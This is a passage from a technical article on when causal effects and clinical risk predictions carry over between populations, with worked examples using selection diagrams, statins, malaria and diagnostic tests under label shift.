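Suppose that people on the drug have a 4% risk of heart disease if their cholesterol is normal and 12% if it is high. In the changed population, half the people take the drug. High cholesterol affects 40% of those who take it and 70% of those who don't, or 55% overall. If everyone took the drug, the risk would be 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 12% = 7.2%. Weighting by the overall 55% would give 8.4%, because it would include the cholesterol of people who are not on the drug.

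In 2011, Pearl and Bareinboim's definition of S-admissibility required Z alone to separate the outcome from the selection nodes, and in 2014 they added X to the conditioning set. The change matters in this example because cholesterol is a collider between its selection node and the drug. Conditioning on cholesterol alone opens a path from the selection node through the drug to heart disease, and conditioning on the drug as well closes it.

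The last line of the derivation also fails if drug use and cholesterol have an unrecorded common cause. People who watch their health may both take the drug and eat less fat, and then P\*(z|x) partly reflects their diet. Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers can often measure the drug's effect on cholesterol with a second randomised trial in the target population. This costs more than observing patients, but it works even if such a common cause exists. They also warn that a difference between P(z|x) and P\*(z|x) does not show which mechanism differs between the populations. If people's bodies respond to the drug in the same way in both populations but different people choose to take it, another formula applies.

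Longer causal chains need the same reasoning several times over. Suppose that a treatment changes W, W changes Z, Z affects the outcome, and the populations differ only in how Z responds to W. Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P\*(y|do(x)) = ΣΣ P(y|do(x),z) P(w|do(x)) P\*(z|w),

where the sums run over z and w. The target population has to supply only the relation between W and Z, which observation can reveal. The trial supplies everything else, and it never needs to estimate the joint effect of the treatment on W, Z and the outcome.

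### Which effects have a formula

In all these formulas, the terms with a do-operator come from the source population, where someone has run an experiment or controlled for confounding. The starred terms have no do-operator, so researchers can estimate them just by observing the target population. An effect is transportable exactly when the rules of the do-calculus can bring it into this form. A researcher can use this criterion to recognise a successful derivation, but not to decide which steps to try or when to give up. The step-by-step procedure in the 2011 paper fails to identify some transportable effects.

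Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, proved that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram does not contain a certain kind of structure. They also gave an algorithm that checks for this structure and is complete, meaning that it returns a correct formula whenever one exists. If the algorithm fails, no amount of data of the assumed kind will make the effect transportable.

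The smallest diagram in which an effect cannot be transported has a treatment, an outcome, an unrecorded common cause of both, and a selection node on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that no formula exists by constructing two models that fit all the data but give different values for the effect. To illustrate their models, suppose half of each population carries a hidden trait, and all of the carriers and no one else take the drug. In the source, the outcome occurs only when a person's drug use and trait do not match. Without intervention, no one there has the outcome, but in a trial that gives everyone the drug, half of them do.

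In the target population, everyone has the outcome. This could be because the outcome now occurs in people whose drug use and trait match, or because it occurs in everyone regardless of either. If everyone in the target took the drug, half would have the outcome in the first case and all would in the second. The source trial and the records of both populations are the same in the two cases, so these data cannot show which figure is right.

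Such a result means that no transport formula follows from the diagram alone. Pearl and Bareinboim call their analysis worst-case because it allows any variable to change the size of any effect. A researcher who assumes more about how causes combine, as Cinelli and Pearl did for Russian roulette, can sometimes transport an effect when the diagram alone is not enough.

Combining several source populations can make an effect transportable when no single source would be enough. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example with two sources, where the effect of interest is that of A on an outcome that also involves two other variables, B and C. The first source differs from the target only in the mechanism of A, so its data can be used to estimate how C depends on A and B. The second differs in the mechanism of C, but experiments there set C directly, which makes this difference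 irrelevant, and they show how B and the outcome respond. Multiplying the two pieces and summing over B and C gives the effect in the target.

These completeness results do not establish whether a prediction can be transported, because they assume that the target's records include outcomes. For example, if the mechanism of the outcome differs between source and target and nothing confounds the treatment, the algorithm can return P\*(y|do(x)) = P\*(y|x). This formula uses only target data, but P\*(y|x) is the unknown quantity that a prediction model has to estimate.

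### The formula for a prediction

The practice's doctors want to know how often patients who take a statin have an event, given the way GPs now prescribe. The arrows into statin use therefore stay in the diagram. Let C be a set of covariates that, together with X, d-separates the outcome from every selection node in this intact diagram. The derivation needs only ordinary probability:

1. P\*(y|x) = P(y|x,s\*).
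2. = Σ P(y|x,c,s\*) P(c|x,s\*), by averaging over the values of C among patients with predictor value x.
3. = Σ P(y|x,c) P(c|x,s\*), because the outcome does not depend on the selection nodes given X and C.
4. = Σ P(y|x,c) P\*(c|x), in the starred notation.

The weights are P\*(c|x), the frequencies of the covariates among target patients with the same predictor value. We cannot drop x from these weights as we dropped do(x) from P(z|do(x),s\*) to get P(z|s\*). Making everyone take a statin would not alter anyone's history, but the patients who now take one have a different history from those who don't. The formula has the same form when X stands for many predictors, although covariates that are themselves predictors need some care.

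In the running example, C is again prior disease. It blocks the path from its own selection node to the event, and also the path from the selection node on statin use that passes through prior disease.

To apply the formula, the practice counts how many of its statin users and non-users have prior disease. Suppose 40% of its patients take a statin, and 60% of users and 10% of non-users have prior disease, which gives the overall 30%. The risk for a statin user is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 6% = 20.4%. For a non-user it is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.2%.

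At the hospital, 80% of statin users and 40% of non-users have prior disease. The hospital's model, whose only predictor is statin use, therefore gives risks of 25.2% for users and 20.8% for non-users.

| | Statin users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model, unchanged | 25.2% | 20.8% |
| Transported prediction for the practice | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Standardised risk in the practice | 13.2% | 17.6% |

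If used unchanged, the hospital's model would predict about 226 events among 1,000 practice patients, but about 149 would occur. The error is largest for non-users, for whom the model predicts nearly twice the actual risk, because non-users at the hospital are four times as likely to have prior disease as those at the practice.

Standardising the risks reverses the order of the two groups, and both orders are correct. Statin users in the practice have more events than non-users because most users already have cardiovascular disease. But the practice's patients would have fewer events if they all took statins than if none did. Someone who read the prediction as an effect would conclude that statins nearly double the risk.

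Transporting a prediction requires a slightly weaker form of positivity than transporting an effect, because it concerns only combinations of predictors and covariates that occur in the target. If every practice patient with prior disease took a statin, the prediction formula would give no weight to untreated patients with prior disease, so the hospital would not need to have seen any. Estimating the effect of withholding statins from everyone would still require hospital data on such patients.

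### Differences in who gets the treatment

Under Pearl and Bareinboim's rules, we can ignore a selection node that points only to the treatment X when transporting an effect because, they explain, randomisation "washes away" differences in people's propensity to receive the treatment. Such a node can change the answer when transporting a prediction.

In a hypothetical second practice, 30% of patients also have prior disease and 40% take a statin, but the GPs prescribe without regard to medical history. The diagram that compares the two practices has one selection node, on statin use. The effect of statins is the same in both practices, with 13.2% of patients having an event if everyone took one and 17.6% if nobody did. The predictions differ because, in the second practice, prior disease is equally common among statin users and non-users. Statin users there have an observed risk of 13.2%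 and non-users 17.6%, compared with 20.4% and 11.2% in the first practice. A model that is perfectly calibrated in one practice would therefore be miscalibrated in the other, even though the practices differ only in how GPs prescribe statins.

This is because statin use is a collider on the path selection node → statin use ← prior disease → event. Intervening on statin use deletes both arrows into it, which removes the path, whereas a prediction conditions on statin use, which opens the path. A statin prescription is evidence of a patient's history only to the extent that GPs prescribe according to that history.

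Conditioning on prior disease as well closes the path again, so the risks in the four strata are the same in both practices. In general, a selection node on a predictor does not stop a prediction from transporting if the other predictors and the covariates block every path from the predictor back through its causes to the outcome.

A latent common cause can make that impossible. Suppose that patients who look after their health are more willing to take a statin and less likely to have an event, and that nobody records this trait. If GPs offer statins only to patients who ask, the users will mostly be people with healthy habits. Their risk will be lower than that of hospital patients with the same history who take a statin, and no recorded covariate can correct for the difference. The effect of statins could still be transported from a trial, but transporting the prediction would require outcome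 data from the practice itself.

The effect can also be harder to obtain than the prediction. If the healthy habits exist but GPs and hospital doctors prescribe the same way, the diagram has a selection node only on prior disease. Conditioning on prior disease then blocks every path from that node to the event, so the prediction carries over. Healthy habits now distort only the estimate of the effect, so the team could not get the effect from hospital records without a trial.

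### The standardised formula in the scoping review

The preprint of the review by Ploddi and colleagues summarises the 2011 paper with the formula P\*(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,C) P\*(C). The preprint's main text has a similar formula for predicting a heart attack, with coronary plaque size as the covariate. Both formulas weight each stratum by its frequency in the whole target population. The result is the standardised risk, which in general does not equal P\*(y|x).

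In the 2011 paper, the sum is a way of writing an effect. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that someone expresses P\*(y|do(x)) without the do operator, as Σ P\*(y|x,c) P\*(c), where C is a set of covariates sufficient to control confounding. This expression contains only ordinary probabilities, so it is easy to mistake for a prediction.

In the running example, the preprint's formula would give statin users a predicted risk of 13.2% when their true risk was 20.4%, and non-users 17.6% when theirs was 11.2%. A routine comparison of total predicted and observed events might miss these errors because they nearly cancel. Among 1,000 patients, the formula predicts about 158 events, and 149 would occur. The errors affect the ranking of patients more than the total. The AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than chance, whereas the correct risks give 0.59.

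The two formulas agree when the covariates have the same distribution at every value of the predictors in the target population, as in the practice that prescribed regardless of history. They also agree when the covariates make no difference to the risk once the predictors are known. Neither condition is likely to hold when a covariate is a reason for treatment or a major cause of the disease, as covariates in a selection diagram tend to be.

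The version of the review that Ploddi and colleagues published in October 2026 no longer has the formula in its main text. It describes S-admissibility in words and gives the formal description in an appendix. Its example is a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from smoking and statin use, in a diagram where these two predictors are enough to separate the outcome from the selection nodes. This is direct transport, so the source risk for each combination of predictors holds in the target and no averaging is needed.

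### What the target population has to measure

To apply the prediction formula, the practice needs data on statin use and prior disease for the same patients, but not on events. A published figure for how common prior disease is in the district would not be enough, because the formula uses separate frequencies for statin users and non-users.

Pearl and Bareinboim generalized this reasoning in the 2011 paper. A statistical relation is observationally transportable over a set of variables V\* if its value in the target follows from the source data, the causal diagrams and the target distribution of only the variables in V\*. V\* lists the variables that someone must measure again in the target. In the running example, these are statin use and prior disease.

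A shorter list of variables costs less to measure and reduces statistical error, since the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of variables. Pearl and Bareinboim add that pooling data from both populations gives more precise estimates of the mechanisms they share.

To find a short list, a researcher can write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. If there are no latent common causes, only the factors whose variables have selection nodes can change. The 2011 paper illustrates this with four abstract variables, which can be given clinical names. Age affects how much people travel, travel to certain regions exposes them to malaria, and malaria causes fever. Age also affects how readily people run a fever. The populations differ only in how travel depends on age. A clinic in the target wants to know how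 likely a feverish patient is to have malaria. The joint distribution in the target is

P(age) × P\*(travel|age) × P(malaria|travel) × P(fever|malaria, age).

Only the second factor has a star. Once the clinic has surveyed travel by age, it can multiply the factors and sum the products over age and travel to obtain the probability of malaria given fever. It does not have to test anyone for malaria or take temperatures.

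Some invented figures show the size of the correction. In both populations, half the people are children, and malaria occurs in 10% of recent travellers and nobody else. Malaria causes fever in 90% of cases, and 5% of adults and 10% of children without malaria also have a fever. In the source, 20% of adults and 10% of children have recently travelled, and 15.4% of feverish patients have malaria. In the target, 5% of each group have recently travelled, and that share falls to 5.7%.

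The list depends on what the researcher wants to know and on what is easy to measure.

| Quantity wanted in the target | Variables to measure again |
|---|---|
| Probability of malaria given fever | Age and travel |
| The same, if travel is hard to record | Age and malaria |
| Effect of malaria on fever | None |

In the second row, the researcher leaves travel out of the diagram. The selection node then points to malaria, and the researcher has to re-estimate the frequency of malaria at each age, which a disease registry might supply. In the last row, averaging over age gives the same effect as averaging over travel, and the age distribution is the same in both populations. This row is more surprising because the distribution of travel has changed, and a researcher could have controlled for confounding by averaging over travel.

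Factoring can also reduce the data needed in the running example. If GPs prescribed exactly as hospital doctors do, the diagram would have no selection node on statin use, and P(statin|prior disease) would carry over from the hospital. The practice would then need only the overall frequency of prior disease, so the district's published figure would be enough. Bayes' rule would convert that figure into the frequencies among statin users and non-users, which would go into the prediction formula as before. This approach requires a stronger assumption about prescribing.

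### Algorithms and software

In small diagrams, a researcher can see by inspection which factors change. Latent common causes make this harder because a change in one mechanism can also alter terms that belong to other variables. The 2011 paper left the systematic treatment of observational transportability to later work. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) provides necessary and sufficient graphical conditions and a complete algorithm for transporting a statistical relation to a target population where fewer variables were measured than in the source.

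At least two R packages can do such derivations. The package causaleffect, by Santtu Tikka, has a function that returns the transport formula for an effect if one exists. The package dosearch, by Tikka, Antti Hyttinen and Juha Karvanen, is more flexible. The user enters the diagram, the distributions available from each population and the quantity wanted, and the program searches for a derivation. A team can therefore specify that the practice has records of statin use and prior disease but none of events, and request the predicted risk.

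## Several predictors, and covariates that are also predictors

Most clinical models have several predictors, and some of these may also be covariates that differ between the source and target populations. For example, cardiovascular models usually include age, and a hospital's patients may be older than those of a general practice. In the supplementary table of their preprint, Ploddi and colleagues write that Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 paper mainly addresses the effect of a single variable X and does not cover predictions from several variables. They also find no cases in the paper where the covariates C overlap with the predictors X, although such overlap is common in observational studies.

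### What the theory covers

The theory allows any number of predictors. The examples in the 2011 paper have a single X, but Pearl and Bareinboim refer to treatment variables in the plural in a footnote. Their 2014 paper, *External Validity*, states the rules of the do-calculus for "arbitrary disjoint sets of nodes", and d-separation also works with sets. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives an algorithm for transporting P(y|x) with any disjoint sets of predictors and outcomes. One of its examples has two predictors, only one of which is recorded in the target population. The literature lacks clinical applications, and the preprint's table also describes the 2011 paper as mostly theoretical.

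Formally, the overlap between predictors and covariates violates the rules, which require the sets to be disjoint. It doesn't affect the graphical test, because conditioning on age twice is the same as conditioning on it once. It does cause a problem when a team averages over the covariates.

Suppose a model predicts cardiovascular events from statin use and age, and the admissible set C consists of age and prior disease. The preprint's formula, Σ P(y|x,c) P\*(c), has a term for every combination of age and prior disease in the target population. For a 70-year-old statin user, one of these terms contains the risk for a patient who is both 70 and 40, which is undefined because no such patient can exist. A programmer might avoid this by letting the age in c overwrite the patient's own age, but the formula would then give the same number for every statin user, whatever their age.

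The correct weights for a prediction, P\*(c|x), largely avoid the problem. For a 70-year-old, any term with an age of 40 is impossible and gets a weight of zero, so the team can leave it out. The overlap is mainly a problem for the preprint's version of the formula.

### Averaging only over the extra covariates

It is cleaner to split the admissible set. The covariates that are also predictors stay fixed at the patient's own values. The rest, the extra covariates N, are the only ones to average over. X and N together contain the same variables as X and C together, so they also separate the outcome from the selection nodes. The derivation of the prediction formula therefore works as before, with N in place of C:

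P\*(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,n) P\*(n|x).

For example, suppose the hospital's model has two predictors, statin use and age over 65, and prior disease is the extra covariate. This example uses new risks. Among hospital patients over 65 who take a statin, an event occurs in 10% of those without prior disease and 36% of those with it. In the practice, 70% of statin users over 65 have prior disease, so the risk for this group is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 36% = 28.2%. If 85% of such patients at the hospital have prior disease, the hospital's model would predict a risk of 32.1% for the same group.

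The weights must come from patients who match on all the predictors. The table shows how the calculation changes if the team takes the frequency of prior disease from a broader group of practice patients.

| Group that supplies the weight | Share with prior disease | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30% | 17.8% |
| All statin users | 60% | 25.6% |
| All patients over 65 | 45% | 21.7% |
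| Statin users over 65 | 70% | 28.2% |

Only the last figure is the prediction for a statin user over 65. The 21.7% answers a different question, which doctors may also ask: what would the risk be if every patient over 65 took a statin? In that case the team intervenes on one predictor and only observes the other. With T for the treatment and V for the other predictors, the formula is

P\*(y|do(t),v) = Σ P(y|do(t),v,n) P\*(n|v).

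The weights depend on v but not on t, provided that V and N precede the treatment. T, V and N must also separate the outcome from the selection nodes after the team deletes the arrows into T and keeps those into V. If the hospital has records but no trial, V and N must also control confounding.

A model with several predictors can therefore answer either question, but a team has to decide which predictors, if any, to treat as interventions. Deleting the arrows into every predictor would make little sense, because nobody can set a patient's age.

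### When the predictors are enough

If every covariate in the admissible set is already a predictor, there is nothing left to average over, so the formula becomes P\*(y|x) = P(y|x) and the model transports unchanged. This would happen in the example if the hospital added prior disease to its model. At both the hospital and the practice, a statin user over 65 would have a risk of 36% with prior disease and 10% without it, and the practice could use the model without collecting any data first.

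In such cases of direct transport, the developer needs causal knowledge only to choose the predictors. The developer can make that choice before knowing exactly where doctors will use the model, if the diagram has a selection node for every mechanism that might differ in a likely target.

Adding the covariate to the model also makes its predictions more informative. A model that averages over prior disease predicts a 28.2% risk for every statin user over 65, although some have a risk of 10% and others 36%. Both versions are calibrated, but only the one that includes prior disease gives these two groups different predictions.

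There can still be good reasons to leave a covariate out. The practice may want to use a published model whose inputs are fixed, or the covariate may come from a test that is too expensive to give everyone. If the covariate were the amount of plaque in the coronary arteries, the practice could scan a sample of its patients once and use the results to estimate P\*(n|x). Its doctors could then apply the transported model to patients who had never had a scan. Ploddi and colleagues note that the covariates that make the populations comparable may also outnumber the model's predictors in a weighting method by Steingrimsson and colleagues.

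### When another predictor breaks transport

It may seem that a developer could ensure transport by including every variable on record. The following invented example shows why this can fail.

In each population, half the patients have severe disease and half have mild disease, but nobody records which. The outcome occurs in 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. A drug has no effect on the outcome. Doctors in the source population give it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, whereas doctors in the target population give it at random.

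In the source, 80% of the drug's users are severe cases, so their risk is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Only 20% of non-users are severe cases, so their risk is 16%. In the target, half of each group are severe cases, so both risks are 25%.

| Risk of the outcome | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who take the drug | 34% | 25% |
| Patients who do not | 16% | 25% |
| All patients | 25% | 25% |
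| All patients, if everyone took the drug | 25% | 25% |

The two populations differ only in how doctors prescribe, so the only selection node points to drug use. The overall risk and the finding that the drug has no effect both carry over. The prediction from drug use does not, because making drug use a predictor opens a path through a collider (selection node → drug use ← severity → outcome), as with statin use in the two practices.

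This mistake would look like an improvement in the source data. A model with no predictors gives everyone a risk of 25% and has an AUC of 0.5. Adding drug use raises the AUC to 0.62 in the source, and a test on further source patients would confirm the improvement. In the target, the AUC would fall back to 0.5. If half the target patients take the drug, the average predicted risk would still be exactly 25%, so comparing the total numbers of predicted and observed events would not reveal the problem.

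In the running example, adding prior disease has the opposite effect and repairs transport. Whether a new predictor helps or harms transport depends on its position in the diagram and on the other predictors, and cannot be determined from how well it predicts the outcome in the source.

If doctors did record severity, the results for the drug example would be as follows.

| Predictors | Extra covariate | Does the prediction transport? |
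|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes, 25% for everyone |
| Drug use | None | No |
| Drug use | Severity | Yes, after averaging, 25% for everyone |
| Severity | None | Yes, 40% or 10% |
| Drug use and severity | None | Yes, 40% or 10% |

The model with no predictors transports, the model with drug use alone does not, and the model with both drug use and severity does. A team therefore has to test the whole set of predictors and extra covariates together. Approving predictors one at a time can give the wrong answer, and so can stopping at the first failure.

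An imperfect measure of severity would remove only part of the error. Suppose that a blood test is positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, regardless of treatment. Among source patients with a positive test, the risk is 38.2% for those who take the drug and 25% for those who do not. Among target patients with a positive test, the risk is 34% whether or not they take the drug. Across all target patients, the average error falls from 9 percentage points without the test to 6.6 with it. Many clinical severity scores are similarly imperfect, so anyone who treats such a score as severity itself in the diagram will overestimate how well the model predicts in the target.

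### A safe starting set

By d-separation, the predictors and extra covariates form an admissible set if they include every direct cause of the outcome in the diagram, no selection node points to the outcome, and the outcome shares no latent common cause with another variable. The set remains admissible if any other variable is added, as long as that variable is not a consequence of the outcome.

This follows from the two ways a path from a selection node can reach the outcome. If the last arrow points into the outcome, the variable just before the outcome is one of its direct causes. That variable is not a collider on the path, so conditioning on it blocks the path. If the path instead reaches the outcome through one of the outcome's consequences, it must contain a collider, because its first arrow points away from the selection node. That collider is also a consequence of the outcome, so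 it blocks the path as long as the set contains no consequences of the outcome.

Drug use made transport fail in the example because severity, a direct cause of the outcome, was missing. Few teams can expect to record every direct cause of a heart attack or a death, so in practice the rule mostly helps identify which missing variables to worry about. A missing cause is most dangerous when it also influences a predictor whose mechanism differs between the populations, as severity influenced prescribing.

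The simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues favoured adjusting for every cause of the outcome. None of the candidate variables was a collider, so the simulations included no case in which adding a variable could invalidate transport.

### Searching for a set

With k candidate predictors, there are 2^k possible sets. The nine predictors in the lung biopsy model give 512 sets, 20 candidates give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. If the team has a diagram, a computer can quickly test whether any one set is admissible, and the team can then compare how well the admissible sets predict the outcome in the source. But testing every set becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows.

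Without a diagram, the team needs data to judge each set. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, propose a way to do this for treatment effects, using a randomised trial from the source population and ordinary patient records, including outcomes, from the target. Their method searches for covariates that are S-admissible and also control confounding. If a set meets both conditions, patients with the same covariates and treatment have the same risk in the trial as in the target records. The method therefore compares the two datasets to calculate the probability that a set qualifies. It also assumes that confounding and the difference between the populations do not happen to cancel each other out.

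Lelova and colleagues note that checking every set in this way is feasible for only "a handful of variables". They prove that if any suitable set exists, there is one within the outcome's Markov boundary, which is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Their algorithm finds this boundary, then starts from an empty set and adds or removes one variable at a time, keeping the change that most improves the fit between the two datasets. This search is much faster, but it could miss two variables that help only together.

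In one simulation, the covariate W was suitable on its own but not together with a second covariate, Z. The method correctly selected W alone, and it predicted outcomes under treatment better than methods that adjusted for both.

The method was less reliable when the populations differed only in a small subgroup. The team took data from an email marketing experiment and altered them so that no set of covariates was suitable. When the alteration affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with only 50 people from the experiment. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the full set in only 10 of 20 runs with 1,000 people. In the other 10 runs, it would have accepted a set that gave wrong answers for some customers.

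The method does not solve the problem for clinical prediction, because it needs outcomes from the target population. A practice with enough of them could recalibrate its model or fit a new one. In addition, the proof about the Markov boundary concerns treatment effects and does not automatically apply to predictions, because in prediction the arrows into the predictors stay in the graph.

A developer with records from several source populations can look for predictors that work in all of them. Ploddi and colleagues describe a procedure for this by de Jong and colleagues. With data from several countries, for example, the procedure leaves out each country in turn, fits models to the others and tests them on the one left out. It selects predictors step by step, penalizing models whose performance is uneven across countries. This might exclude drug use in the example above if some of the countries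 prescribed the drug by severity and others at random. It could not do so if every source country prescribed by severity and only the target did not. In de Jong and colleagues' case studies, the selected predictors gave more stable models, but calibration and discrimination still varied between populations.

### What the target has to record

Without joint records of the predictors and the extra covariates, a team can usually only bound the transported risk. Suppose that half of the practice's patients over 65 take a statin according to one survey, and 45% have prior disease according to another. Neither survey shows how many of the statin users have prior disease. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, so the risk for a statin user over 65 could be anywhere from 10% to 33.4%. Larger surveys would not narrow this range unless the same people answered both questions.

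The number of frequencies to estimate also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no predictors define 1,024 kinds of patient. With three yes-or-no extra covariates, each kind needs seven frequencies (the eighth follows from the others), or 7,168 in total. A standardised risk for the whole population would need only seven. For many kinds of patient, even a large practice will have few or no examples, so it has to estimate P\*(n|x) with a regression model that also uses data from similar patients. Any error in that model carries over into the predicted risks.

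As with a single predictor, the practice would need less data if its GPs prescribed statins just as hospital doctors do. Suppose that, among hospital patients over 65, 78% of those with prior disease and 27% of those without it take a statin. Of 1,000 practice patients over 65, 450 have prior disease. At the hospital's rates, about 351 of them would take a statin, as would about 149 of the other 550. This makes 500 statin users, 70% of whom have prior disease, as in the worked example. The practice could therefore replace its own survey with a published figure for how common prior disease is among people over 65. For a model with more predictors, it would need a similar assumption about each predictor whose relation to prior disease it had not measured.

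Some covariates need no measurement. In another of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, the outcome depends on the predictor and on a second cause, D, while the predictor depends on a variable C. The prediction carries over even if the distributions of C and the predictor change. If the distribution of D changes, transporting the prediction requires measuring D in the target, even though D is not a predictor. Its overall frequency there is enough, because D is unrelated to the predictor in this example.

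## Predictors that are consequences of the disease

The safe starting set excludes consequences of the outcome. Developers can usually follow this rule for prognostic models, because a future heart attack cannot have affected the predictors, but usually not for diagnostic models. In diagnosis, the disease is already present or absent, and the most informative predictors, such as a cough, a shadow on an X-ray or a raised blood marker, are effects of it.

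*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between causal prediction, which infers effects from causes, and anticausal prediction, which infers causes from effects. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image, and the program has to infer the intention from the image. Prognosis is mostly causal and diagnosis mostly anticausal, but a gene variant that causes Alzheimer's disease can help to diagnose it, and a prognostic model may use a blood marker that an undetected tumour has already raised.

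The simplest diagnostic model has one predictor, a test result, and its causal graph is disease → test. If the disease is more common in one population, a selection node points to the disease. No variable lies between them, so conditioning cannot block the path. If the test behaves differently between populations, the path is selection node → test ← disease. The test is then a collider, and using it as a predictor opens the path. Neither diagram has an admissible set, but a team can still recover the target risk in the first.

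### When only the frequency of the disease differs

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that 90% of people with the disease test positive and 90% of people without it test negative. Both figures hold in the source, a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, and in the target, a general practice where 5% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
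|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| True positive tests | 270 | 45 |
| False positive tests | 70 | 95 |
| Risk after a positive test | 79% | 32% |
| Risk after a negative test | 4.5% | 0.6% |

A model from the clinic would tell practice patients with a positive test that their risk was 79%, more than twice the true figure. Bayes' rule gives the correct one:

P\*(y|x) = P(x|y) P\*(y) / Σ P(x|y′) P\*(y′),

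where the sum runs over having and not having the disease. The clinic's records supply P(x|y), and only the prevalence P\*(y) has to come from the practice.

The practice can work out its prevalence without diagnosing anyone, because it knows that 14% of its patients test positive. If p is the prevalence, then 0.14 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%. Epidemiologists call this calculation the Rogan-Gladen estimator. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, it fails if the test is equally likely to be positive in people with and without the disease, because the denominator is then zero.

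The prevalence estimate can also be imprecise. With 1,000 practice patients, its 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 7.7%, even if the team knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The risk after a positive test could then be anywhere from 18% to 43%.

An admissible set is therefore sufficient for transporting a prediction, but not necessary. Admissibility requires some conditional risk of the outcome to be the same in both populations. In this example every such risk differs, but the frequency of each test result given disease status is the same, and that is enough to transport the prediction. The example meets Pearl and Bareinboim's definition of observational transportability, with the test as the only variable to measure again. The graph alone cannot establish this, because the same graph also describes a useless test whose results contain no information about the prevalence. An algorithm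 that uses only the graph therefore has to report failure, even for a good test.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the calculation to models with any number of predictors, such as the pixels of an X-ray. Its example is a hypothetical pneumonia model that was trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and flags 5% of patients in January. The method uses the model's prediction as the test result. It measures how often the model flags source patients with and without pneumonia, then solves the same equation for the January prevalence. The model can be inaccurate or miscalibrated, as long as its errors follow the same pattern in both populations.

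With several diseases, there is one equation for each possible test result, and the team solves the equations together. Every disease in the target must also occur in the source, and the diseases must produce distinguishable patterns of results. Schölkopf and colleagues' version of this requirement implies that there must be at least as many possible results as groups of patients to tell apart. A yes-or-no test cannot give separate prevalences for influenza and pneumonia, because it has only two results and there are at least three groups (influenza, pneumonia and neither).

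Once the team knows the new prevalence, it can correct each predicted risk, provided the model was calibrated in the source. In the example, it multiplies every patient's predicted odds of disease by (5/95)/(30/70), or about 0.12. In a logistic model this changes only the intercept, which researchers would otherwise need outcome data to reset.

### When a recorded cause explains the difference

Sometimes a disease is rarer in the target because a cause recorded in both populations, such as age, is distributed differently. Suppose the disease affects 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones in both populations, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 at every age. Older people make up 60% of source patients and 10% of target patients. The risk given a positive test alone is then 57% in the source and 26% in the target.

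The selection node now points to age, and conditioning on age blocks the path selection node → age → disease. A model with age and the test as predictors gives a risk of 16% for younger patients with a positive test and 69% for older ones, and these figures hold in both populations. A diagnostic model that uses a consequence of the disease can therefore transport directly if it also includes the causes responsible for the change in prevalence.

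If the prevalence within each age group differs too, the team can estimate it separately for each group. For example, if 18% of older patients test positive, their prevalence is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalizes this situation, in which the frequency of the disease at a given age changes but the symptoms of people of the same age and disease status do not.

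### When the test behaves differently

Now suppose that 10% of patients have the disease in both populations, but the target uses a test kit with a higher threshold. Sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and specificity rises from 0.9 to 0.95. In the source, 9% of patients are true positives and 9% are false positives, so the risk after a positive test is 50%. In the target, 7% are true positives and 4.5% are false positives, so the risk is 61%. The risk after a negative test is 1.2% in the source and 3.4% in the target.

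Reweighting cannot recover these figures. The team could give more weight to source patients who tested negative until 11.5% tested positive, as in the target, but half of those who tested positive would still have the disease.

Correcting for prevalence would make the predictions worse. A team that assumed the test behaved the same way would infer a prevalence of (0.115 − 0.10)/0.80, or 1.9%, from the 11.5% positive rate. It would then lower the risk after a positive test from 50% to 15%, when the correct risk is 61%.

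A covariate can help if it explains why the test behaves differently in the target and is not an effect of the disease. Suppose another illness also makes the test positive and is more common in the target. The path is then selection node → other illness → test ← disease, and recording the other illness blocks it. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that a test's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. Severity is harder to handle because it is a consequence of having the disease, so recording it would amount to making the diagnosis.

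Such differences are common. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

Even the lower rate would distort the calculation for the general practice. Prevalence there is 25 percentage points lower than in the clinic, so specificity would be about 0.925 instead of 0.9, and 11.6% of patients would test positive. The estimated prevalence would be 2% instead of the true 5%, and the estimated risk after a positive test would be 16% instead of the true 39%. Small errors in specificity matter most where the disease is rare, because most positive results there are false.

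The same article gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its positive likelihood ratio, the frequency of positive results in people with the disease divided by the frequency in people without it, was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with a higher one. For a patient whose risk before the test was 20%, a positive result would raise the risk to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second. The test would have a different overall sensitivity or specificity in two populations with different blood pressures, even if it worked identically in patients with the same blood pressure.

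### When both may differ

If prevalence and test behaviour may both have changed, the practice has one observed number, the share of positive tests, and three unknowns. All of the following fit a rate of 14%:
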